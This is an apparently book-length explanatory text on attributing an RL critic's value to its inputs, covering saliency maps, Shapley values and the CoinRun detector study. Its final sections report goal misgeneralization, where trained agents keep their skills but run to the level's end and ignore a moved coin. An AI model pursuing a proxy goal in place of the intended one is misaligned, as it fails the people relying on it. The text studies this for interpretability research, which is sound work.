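| Removal | fall in output when only this input is removed | 1 | 0.7 |
| Squared removal | half the square of that fall | 0.5 | 0.245 |

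The gradient and removal agree here only because the output changes linearly with each input. All four rows show the effect of what is in view now, and none identifies a future reward.

In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues saw the critic's map highlight an alien just before the agent shot it, which they interpreted as anticipation of the reward. This is plausible, but in another scene the map also highlighted an alien that the agent had recently destroyed, which could no longer yield a reward. In Breakout, the critic's map was almost blank before the agent began to tunnel through the bricks. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for another 70 frames.

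Unhighlighted regions may also matter to the output, because these agents had a memory of earlier frames and the blur affected only the latest one. In one Pong scene, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues explained that the ball's movements were predictable. If the network had stored them in memory, blurring the ball would change the output little, even though the output depended on where the ball was.

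### Stories read off the maps

Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel in Breakout to test an explanation that people had drawn from a map, and the highlighting did not follow. They ran similar tests in Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. To test this, they fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. The correlations between the two changes ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. They also tested the explanation that the agent watched for nearby enemies. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them.

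They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish explanations without further experiments. The results count against the explanations people drew from the maps more than against the maps themselves. If a network responds to a tunnel only on one side of the screen, a map that highlights only that side is faithful. Their experiments mostly concerned how agents act, but inferring that a critic predicts a reward from an alien because its map highlights the alien has the same weakness.

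In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism with a more systematic procedure. They added up the highlighting over each object, averaged it over many screens, and followed it through training. They compared agents trained under controlled conditions and tested whether the highlighting matched behaviour. In Breakout, about 60 per cent of the highlighting fell on the bricks for two methods that learn action values, and about 20 per cent for two actor-critic methods. Changing the colour of the bricks made the action-value agents fail almost completely but did not harm the actor-critic agents' performance.

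Beylier and colleagues' main mapping method passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that this method can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so Beylier and colleagues repeated their key results with gradient and perturbation maps.

They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that never gave a reward. Trained agents' maps still highlighted this ball, and the agents hit it in some tests where they had to choose between the two balls. Even a stable, well-tested map can therefore highlight an object that gives no reward. The maps for their actor-critic agents came from a layer that the actor and critic shared, so these maps don't isolate the critic's value.

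### Joint effects and learned masks

Changing one region at a time can miss inputs that work together. Suppose a critic's output is 1 if either of two torches is lit:

$$\hat V(a,b) = a + b - ab$$

With both torches lit, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the removal map is 0 for both. The gradient is also 0 for both. Integrated gradients from a dark baseline give each torch 0.5, because the path passes through points where the output still depends on both torches.

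Zuo, Khan and colleagues make a similar objection to perturbation maps in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) and propose learning the whole mask at once. Their system, VisionMask, trains a separate network to produce a mask for each possible action while the agent stays fixed. The agent should choose the same action when given only the pixels inside that action's mask, and should favor no action when given only the remaining pixels. A penalty on the mask's area keeps it from covering the whole screen.

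In Super Mario Bros, the agent chose its original action on 95.9 per cent of screens masked by VisionMask, compared with 16.9 per cent of screens masked using the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. In a driving simulator, the figures were 98.1 and 92.7 per cent. The comparison favours VisionMask because it is trained for almost exactly this test, while the older maps were never meant to serve as masks. Before VisionMask, *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already described learned masks that preserved an agent's behaviour.

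Learned masks still depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Zuo and colleagues measured how quickly the chosen action became likely as they restored the highlighted pixels. The score was 67.5 when the hidden pixels had the background colour and 51.7 when they were black.

VisionMask explains actions. We could adapt it to a critic by looking for the smallest mask that keeps $\hat V$ the same, but that mask could hide important causes whose effects cancel out. For example, if a treasure adds 0.5 to the output and a trap subtracts 0.5, hiding both leaves the output unchanged. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead builds separate masks for the policy and the state value into the agent. Like other explanations built into the agent, this can't be applied to a critic that has already finished training.

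### Recent work on value outputs

A map of the actor can't replace a map of the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that separate actor and critic networks specialize in different information. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, mapped the policy's gradients in PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. At higher screen resolutions, the gradients became more concentrated on important objects, although one widely used network design tended to spread them out. The actor and critic shared the layers that process the image, but these results don't show whether the critic's gradients would become more concentrated too. A spread-out map alone doesn't show whether the output depends on many parts of the scene or the gradients are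 noisy.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, calculate gradients of a value built from successor features. They keep only the pixels with the largest gradients and use the resulting images to train the agent's vision. They don't use the maps as explanations, but this kind of value has a useful property. If the value is a weighted sum of predicted events, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the events' gradients:

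$$\frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{\partial \hat\psi_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term is a map for one event, so we could see which pixels affect the predicted chest openings and which affect the predicted injuries. But we can label the maps this way only if the successor features correspond to named events. Sun and colleagues use learned features that have no names, and an ordinary critic has no successor features.

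Other recent work maps the outputs of reward models, networks that score a language model's text. A reward model has a single output, like a critic, but it judges text instead of predicting an agent's future rewards. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how replacing each token (a piece of text) with a neutral one would change the score. They multiply the score's gradient by the difference between the two tokens' numerical representations, which avoids running the network again for every token. Training on these estimates raised one model's result on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 11.5 per cent over training on a single reward for the outcome. The estimates can still be wrong where the score is flat, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues. *reward-lens* (2026) tested a related shortcut,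 which divides the score among a network's internal components. On two reward models, a component's share did not predict how much the score depended on it.

### Gradients through a learned simulator

An ordinary map stops at the current input because the critic's calculation starts there. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, proposes extending gradients through the environment. It uses a neural network trained to simulate CoinRun, with the trained agent fixed inside it. Since every step of the simulation is differentiable, gradients can pass from a later event back through the agent's actions and the simulated world to the present screen. If the simulator also predicted rewards, we could choose a reward ten steps ahead and calculate which present pixels affect it.

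The evidence so far is thin. In one example, a buzzsaw on the screen contributed to the agent's jump over it. The draft also reports that the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often after its internal representations of buzzsaws and boxes were swapped. It has only a placeholder where the statistics should be.

The simulator needed plain black backgrounds, and its episodes sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin, the game's only source of reward. It also followed only the agent's most likely actions, whereas a value averages over all the actions the agent might take. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) needs no simulator because it estimates gradients of expected reward from a language model's sampled outputs. It attributes that reward to the model's hidden activations, not to a critic's inputs.

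Even a perfect simulator would not show how the critic calculates its value. If the critic's value depends only on the torch above the chest, gradients through the simulator would still connect the reward to the chest.

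## Shapley values for state features

When a critic's output depends on several inputs together, each input's share depends on the order in which we add them. For the critic $0.3k + 0.7kc$, the key gets 0.3 if we add it before the chest and 1 if we add it after. The Shapley value averages an input's shares over every order, so the key gets 0.65 and the chest gets 0.35. Integrated gradients gives the same result here.

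### Definition and axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two can pass a bill, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

For a critic, the members of the group are the features of the state, such as the agent's position or whether it has the key. A coalition $C$ is any subset of the full set of features $F$, and $v(C)$ is the coalition's worth. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

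$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\left[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\right]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the coalition $C$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the value of $v$ when every feature is known and its value when none is. Linearity requires the shares for a weighted sum of two games to be the same weighted sum of the shares for each game. Symmetry gives equal shares to features that always add the same amount, and nullity gives nothing to a feature that never adds anything. Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Dividing the total equally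 among all features satisfies the other three but still gives a share to features that have no effect.

### The prediction game

The axioms leave open what a coalition is worth. In what Beechey and colleagues call the prediction game, it is the critic's expected output given only the features in the coalition:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\,\right]$$

The average runs over the states that the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Suppose these are the states:

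| Agent's situation | Share of visits | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key, sees a chest | 10% | 0.9 |
| Has the key, sees no chest | 40% | 0.4 |
| No key, sees a chest | 30% | 0.5 |
| No key, no chest | 20% | 0 |

If we know only that the agent has the key, the expected output is $(0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4)/0.5 = 0.5$. This differs from the 0.4 for an agent that has the key and sees no chest, because a chest may be in view without our knowing it. Similarly, the expected output is 0.6 if we know only that a chest is in view, and 0.4 if we know nothing. For an agent with the key and a chest in view, the shares are:

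| Order | Key adds | Chest adds |
|---|---|---|
| Key first | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Chest first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 |

These shares don't show which event is rewarded. Suppose that opening a chest gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the critic's outputs are the agent's chances of eventually opening one. Now suppose the chests are empty and the reward of 1 is for turning a key in a lock. The agent turns a key exactly when it opens a chest, so every value and every visit stays the same, and the key and the chest again get 0.2 and 0.3. The two games would differ only if the agent came across an unlocked chest.

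The shares also add up to only 0.5 of the 0.9. The other 0.4 is the average output over all visited states, so a reward the agent expects equally everywhere gives no feature any credit. For the same reason, Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's share in this game averages zero over the states the agent visits, so these averages can't show which features matter most overall.

The shares can change even when the critic does not. If the agent visited the four kinds of state equally often, the key would still get 0.2, but the chest would get 0.25.

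### Explaining a predictor or explaining performance

Before *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, several researchers had applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, directly to value functions, for example in power-system control. The paper argues that the results don't measure how much each feature helps the agent. An agent that could not see a feature might act differently and get a different return. Applying SHAP to the value function doesn't account for this, because it averages values that all assume the agent sees every feature and follows its usual policy.

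One of the paper's examples is a grid two cells wide and three high, with goals in the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal gives 10. The best move is always up, so the value is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row. The agent is equally likely to be in any of these four cells, so the expected value is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. In the bottom row, learning the row lowers this to 8, whether or not the column is already known. The row gets a Shapley value of −0.5 and the column gets 0. But an agent that couldn't see its row would still move up and get 8, so seeing the row contributes nothing to its performance.

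The prediction game is still useful for studying a critic, since a critic is a predictor and the −0.5 correctly describes its output. But this objection limits what we can conclude from the −0.5, because the environment has no such penalty. The number only reflects that the bottom row is one move further from the goal than the middle row.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

SVERL, a later framework by Beechey and colleagues, defines a separate game for each quantity to be explained and divides that quantity among the state features. The behaviour game divides the probability of an action. When some features are hidden, it averages the policy's action probabilities over the visited states that match the known features. The outcome game divides the agent's actual expected return. In this game, the agent uses the averaged probabilities in the state under study and follows its normal policy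 everywhere else. The prediction game divides an estimate of the return, such as a critic's output.

They illustrate the games with a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. The car turns right, although a left turn would lead to the destination just as quickly. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn ends the trip. Each move subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

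| Game | Direction and distance, first junction | Direction and distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the chosen turn) | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

Direction and distance get equal shares because either one alone identifies the junction. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return. At the second, a car that saw neither feature would turn the wrong way half the time and average $(9 - 1)/2 = 4$ points, so the sign is worth 5 points.

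A feature can help the agent while lowering the critic's estimate. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, one clue left two possible codes. The clue had a positive share in the outcome game because it helped the agent choose its next guess, but a negative share in the prediction game because a different clue would have left only one code.

Only the prediction game uses the critic's output, and it readily assigns credit to features that help the agent reach a reward but aren't rewarded themselves. In Taxi, the only positive reward is for delivering the passenger, but having the passenger on board raised the predicted return in one state. In another state, a passenger waiting elsewhere lowered it.

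Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, and their own work illustrates the danger. The 2023 paper reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to its performance than its $x$ coordinate. It gave the plausible explanation that a taxi that knew only $x$ might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and lose 10 points. The researchers later discovered that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' shares, so they had been explaining the wrong numbers. They say the original discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the coalitions.

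### What replaces a hidden feature

The prediction game above fills in hidden features with values that fit the known ones, which is called the conditional treatment. The marginal treatment draws the hidden values from all visited states, whatever the known features are:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\hat V(s_C, S_{\bar C})\,\right]$$

Here $\bar C$ is the set of hidden features. A third option replaces hidden features with a fixed baseline, as integrated gradients do.

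The choice matters most when features occur together. Suppose half of the visited states have a torch and a chest, and the other half have neither. The critic responds only to the torch, with an output of 1 when it is there and 0 when it isn't. In a state with both objects, the shares are:

| Treatment of hidden features | Torch | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
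| Baseline with neither object | 1 | 0 |

The conditional treatment gives the chest half the credit because seeing the chest is enough to know that the torch is there. This correctly describes the information in the scene, but it is wrong about which inputs affect the output, since removing the chest wouldn't change the output. The chest's share also doesn't show that the method has found the real reward source behind the torch. If a rug lay under every chest, the torch, chest and rug would each get a third of the credit.

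The marginal treatment has a different weakness. It evaluates the critic on a scene with a torch but no chest, which never occurred in training, so a real network's output could be arbitrary. For this reason, Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional treatment. They add that trained networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so it matters less that the marginal treatment gives unused features exactly zero.

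Researchers outside reinforcement learning also disagree about how to treat absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that some recommend the marginal treatment for almost all purposes, while others prefer the conditional one for risk management. It says the two treatments answer different questions and are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional treatment standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of the widely used TreeSHAP software default to the marginal one. Fixed baselines require the least computation, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that their results are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. A critic's Shapley values are therefore hard to interpret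 without knowing which treatment produced them.

### Cost and approximation

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions, and the worth of each is an average over the visited states. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states. Calculating the values for one state in full could involve more than 11 billion terms, which they describe as close to the feasible limit. *BXRL* (2026) notes that in 2023 they tested their method only on problems with exact solutions, not on neural-network policies.

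*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with two networks. The first receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the critic's output for the full state. Different states can look the same once masked, so the network learns the critic's average output for those states, which is the worth of the coalition. The second network outputs a share for every feature at once. It is trained to make the shares of the features in each coalition add up as closely as possible to $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$. The method then spreads any remaining error equally over all features so that the total is exact.

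Beechey and Şimşek checked the results for the outcome game against exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, although errors in the first network made the second less accurate. In a grid world with adjustable size, the training needed to explain predictions grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features.

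They also applied the method to a Mastermind game with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. For the prediction game, each network settled after about a million updates. Nobody can calculate the exact shares for a game this large, so the accuracy of the approximate shares is unknown. The second network's final error measures only how well it fits the first network's approximations. The shares add up to the correct total, but this isn't evidence of their accuracy because the last step guarantees it.

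A critic keeps changing while it trains. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent. The errors in the prediction shares rose sharply as the agent improved when the networks had one or two updates for each update to the agent, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. In a test on the behaviour game, replacing the first network with single sampled states halved the training time and gave more accurate shares.

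A screen has thousands of pixels, so they need to be grouped in some way. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses each Atari screen into 16 learned features and calculates their Shapley values for the policy's actions. This makes the calculation manageable, but the features have no names, and the Shapley values explain the actor rather than the critic. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, so all its Shapley values were negligible. A critic with the same output everywhere would also give every feature a Shapley value of zero, however large the reward it predicted.

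### Counterfactual Shapley values

An ordinary Shapley value compares a state with the average state. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the gap between the best action and an alternative among the state's features. It measures that gap using either the action values or the values of the states that the two actions lead to.

In one grid world, moving right from the corner leads to a state worth 11, with shares of 3.2 for the row and 7.8 for the column. Moving up into the wall leaves the agent in the corner, which is worth 9, with shares of 3.2 for the row and 5.8 for the column. The counterfactual shares are the differences, 0 for the row and 2 for the column. The difference in value between the two moves therefore comes entirely from the column, which only the move to the right changes.

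By the linearity axiom, these shares equal the difference between the ordinary ones, so the method adds a more useful comparison but no new information about the critic. Shi and colleagues also train a new network for each subset of features, so a coalition's worth describes what another agent would learn with fewer inputs. This may differ from how the original critic uses its inputs.

Linearity also lets us divide each feature's share among predicted events, as with the gradients of a value built from successor features. The key's 0.2 would come entirely from predicted chest openings in the game where chests give the reward, and entirely from predicted key turns in the game where turning the key gives it. But we would already need to know the reward for each event, because the two events always happen together.

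## The CoinRun value network

A game screen is a grid of pixels, so dividing a critic's output among the objects on it first requires knowing which parts of the network respond to which objects. In 2020, researchers worked this out for a network that plays CoinRun, and showed how much a coin, an enemy or a buzzsaw on the screen raised or lowered the critic's output. In later tests, the same agent ran straight past the coin when someone moved it.

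### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to test how well agents perform on new levels. A program generates each level, so the supply is practically unlimited. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between. The level ends when the character touches an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward, so we know in advance that the answer to the future question is the coin for every state's value.

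The team trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its network has no memory and receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, so the game shows the character's speed as two shaded squares in the top left corner. Five convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image, feed into layers that combine information from the whole screen. The actor and the critic share every layer except the last, which has nine outputs for the policy and one for the value.

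The discount factor was 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away is still worth about 90 per cent of its reward. With the reward scaled to 1, the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, and the team reported it as a percentage. The trained agent failed fewer than 1 in 100 levels.

### Dividing the value among detectors

The team applied integrated gradients to the third convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The critic is $\hat V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A$ computes this layer's activations from the screen $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. The integration path runs from zero activations to the actual ones, so the attributions add up to $\hat V(x) - F(0)$. The team found that $F(0)$ was about the same size as the critic's average output, so the attributions roughly explain why a screen has a higher or lower value than usual.

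At each position on the screen, this layer has 32 activations, called channels. To reduce them to a few readable types, the team took several thousand screens and put the attributions in a large table $M$, with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel. They then looked for two smaller tables, without negative entries, whose product is close to $M$:

$$M \approx WH$$

In this non-negative matrix factorization, each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every direction at one position. Attributions can be negative, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

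Factorizing the attributions rather than the activations favours directions that matter to the value, since a network may respond strongly to something that hardly affects its output. Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels, and the attributions were concentrated in a few places. On one screen, ten combinations of position and direction made up more than 80 per cent of the total absolute attribution.

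The finished map shows each direction in its own colour over the game screen. Coins usually had positive attributions, while enemies and buzzsaws usually had negative ones. Touching a buzzsaw carries no penalty in CoinRun, so a buzzsaw's negative attribution reflects only a lower chance of reaching the coin.

The maps helped the team understand some of the agent's rare failures. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, so it moved too far to the right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

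### Naming the detectors

The colours are hard to interpret without knowing what each direction responds to. A common way to find out is feature visualization, which starts with random noise and changes the image by gradient steps to activate a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. This can produce recognizable patterns for networks trained on photographs, but for the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first.

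The team tried shifting the image slightly between steps, penalizing extreme colours, changing the objective, and retraining the agent on a game with randomly drawn characters and objects. None of these changes made a noticeable difference. They suspect that an agent can play CoinRun by recognizing a few small pixel patterns. This may work on real game screens but make the network respond unpredictably to the artificial images generated during feature visualization.

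For each direction, the researchers searched several thousand real game screens for the patches that activated it most, then wrote a label by hand. Some labels were simple, such as "coin", and others were less certain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

These examples can only show combinations that occur in the game. Every coin in training was at the end of a level, so a detector for coins would have nearly the same examples as a detector for coins near the end wall. The strongest examples may also not show everything a detector responds to. When the team repeated the search separately for each screen position, they found that the coin direction also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which appears when the agent is moving right at full speed.

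### Imaginary coins and buzzsaws

To find mistakes, the team calculated advantages with the method PPO uses in training. They looked for steps where the result was unusually good or bad compared with the critic's estimate, then examined the maps.

At one such moment, the critic's output rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. The map traced the rise to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which had activated the coin detector. At another moment, the output fell from 94 to 85 per cent. The agent's grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw detector. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the map attributed most of the drop to the figure.

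These errors, which the team called hallucinations, were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. Simulating the rest of the level could not have linked the first one to a patch of background.

The coin explanation is plausible, and painting over the yellow-brown shape would be an easy test. The buzzsaw explanation is less certain because, on that screen, most directions had large positive and large negative attributions at once, and a significant part of the total lay outside all the directions in the map. The team had no good explanation for this and advised care with screens that produce extreme outputs.

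### Removing a detector

The team tested two of their detectors by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, the following matrix removes it:

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the activations by $P$ sets the part that lies along $v$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. For example, with two channels and $v = (1, 0)$, activations of $(5, 2)$ become $(0, 2)$. The team built this multiplication into the weights of the next layer, so the rest of the network no longer received the buzzsaw signal. They did the same for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause:

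| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the other failures. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These edits are much stronger evidence for the labels than the maps alone, since removing a mislabeled direction would have increased a different kind of failure.

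In the last row, an agent that can't see buzzsaws at all fails 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, so the edit caused only about 39 per cent of the possible increase. Repeated edits raised this share to around 50 per cent, but further edits damaged the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map did not identify.

The edits also leave the critic largely untested. The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, but collisions depend on the actor, so the failure rates don't measure how much the value changed. Both edits concerned hazards. Removing the coin direction would have revealed more about the source of the value, because it would have shown whether the critic's output near the end of a level depended on seeing the coin.

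### The diversity hypothesis

The team could find interpretable detectors in only one layer, which identifies objects. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects from level to level, but the textures that earlier layers process hardly vary, and neither do the rules of the game. The team proposed that a network develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data is diverse enough at that level. They call this the diversity hypothesis.

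The argument for the "only if" part is that a network trained on little variety can rely on accidental details, so it doesn't need general features. For instance, an agent that always plays the same levels can do well by memorizing them. The "if" part is weaker, because variety can't produce a detector for something that doesn't matter to the task.

As a first test, the team trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its critic's output rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that it had memorized how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The team then trained two networks for each of seven training set sizes. Two researchers judged eight features from each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table averages the two networks and the two researchers:

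| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99 per cent of the levels they had trained on. The ones with readable features were the ones that also handled new levels.

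The trend is clear, but the individual judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75 per cent. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear. They described the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven. They also tried to improve feature visualization with randomly drawn objects, and the failure of that attempt suggested the hypothesis might need refining.

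Another problem is that the scoring method partly tests what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A feature scored well if it focused consistently on the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. A background object with a large attribution would count against a feature, even if an overfitted critic did depend on that object.

Even with 100,000 levels, the coin was always at the end, although the platforms and enemies varied. If the diversity hypothesis is right, there was little reason to expect a detector that distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

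### The agent that ignores the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained their own PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers also tested the published agent whose critic had given coins a positive attribution, and it ignored the moved coin too.

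In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the rewards in training were correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, or able to learn it with a little extra training. An agent that couldn't reach the moved coin would lack a skill, so its failure wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization.

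Agents sometimes collect a moved coin by running into it. To measure how often, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right, without looking at the screen. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

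Varying the coin's position in a few training levels reduces the problem. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels. At 2 per cent, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as the original agents, although they also died or got stuck more often. Evidently the agents could learn to look for the coin, but didn't need to in the ordinary levels.

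### Testing the critic directly

The agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine what its critic responds to, because the actor doesn't use the critic's value estimate to choose actions. The agent could run past a coin even if the critic's output rose when the coin came into view.

Koch and colleagues first used the original team's tools. On levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution in the published network's maps. When they derived new directions from these levels, no single direction represented coins. Several had coins among their strongest examples, along with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

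When they described this on a research forum, a member of the original team pointed out several confounds:

- The published network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from a later version without the speed squares in the corner. The screens therefore differed from the training screens in more than the coin's position.
- The new levels supplied both the directions and the attributions. A coin direction could still have affected the value but too weakly for the factorization to select it. Taking the directions from ordinary levels and the attributions from the new ones would have tested this.
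- A fall in the coin's attribution could mean that the detector responded less to a moved coin, or that later layers gave its signal less weight. It was probably some of both.
- A direction that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in most of its strongest examples.

The later version of the paper tested the critic more directly, using the researchers' own agents. In a sample of 950, the value peaked at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on it.

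Koch and colleagues had also made gradient maps of the critic's output, but these gave a less clear result. The end wall was prominent in the maps, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally were too. The signs of the gradients were hard to interpret, since a buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the value, so the researchers considered only the size of each gradient. From the maps alone, they concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

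### How a map can mislead

The original team had already described how objects that always occur together can make attributions hard to interpret. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, and that the end always has a coin and a long wall. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall. It could equally add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. We can add a third critic, which gives the coin nothing and the wall 2 points:

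| Critic | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin, 1 for the wall | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for the coin, −1 for the wall | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 for the coin, 2 for the wall | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics are equally accurate in training, where the coin is always next to the wall. The critics that Koch and colleagues tested behaved like the third.

If the network had separate detectors for coins and walls, an attribution map could distinguish the three critics. It would attribute 1, 3 or 0 points to the coin, and each number would accurately describe the calculation. But suppose the detector labelled "coin" responds only to a coin beside a wall. In ordinary levels it is active whenever a coin is in view, and it raises the value. The map would correctly show that the network had detected the coin and that this detector contributed to the output.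 But a coin in the middle of a level, away from any wall, would contribute nothing, so the map would be misleading about what the value depends on when the coin and the wall are apart.

Such a detector would explain why the published network's maps stopped attributing value to the coin on the altered levels. It would also fit the imaginary coin, which was next to a wall. But the evidence doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the published critic responds to coins and only its actor doesn't. The 950 comparisons came from different agents with a different network design, so they don't settle what the published critic does. Comparing the published critic's output on an ordinary level with and without a coin in the middle would help decide between the two explanations.

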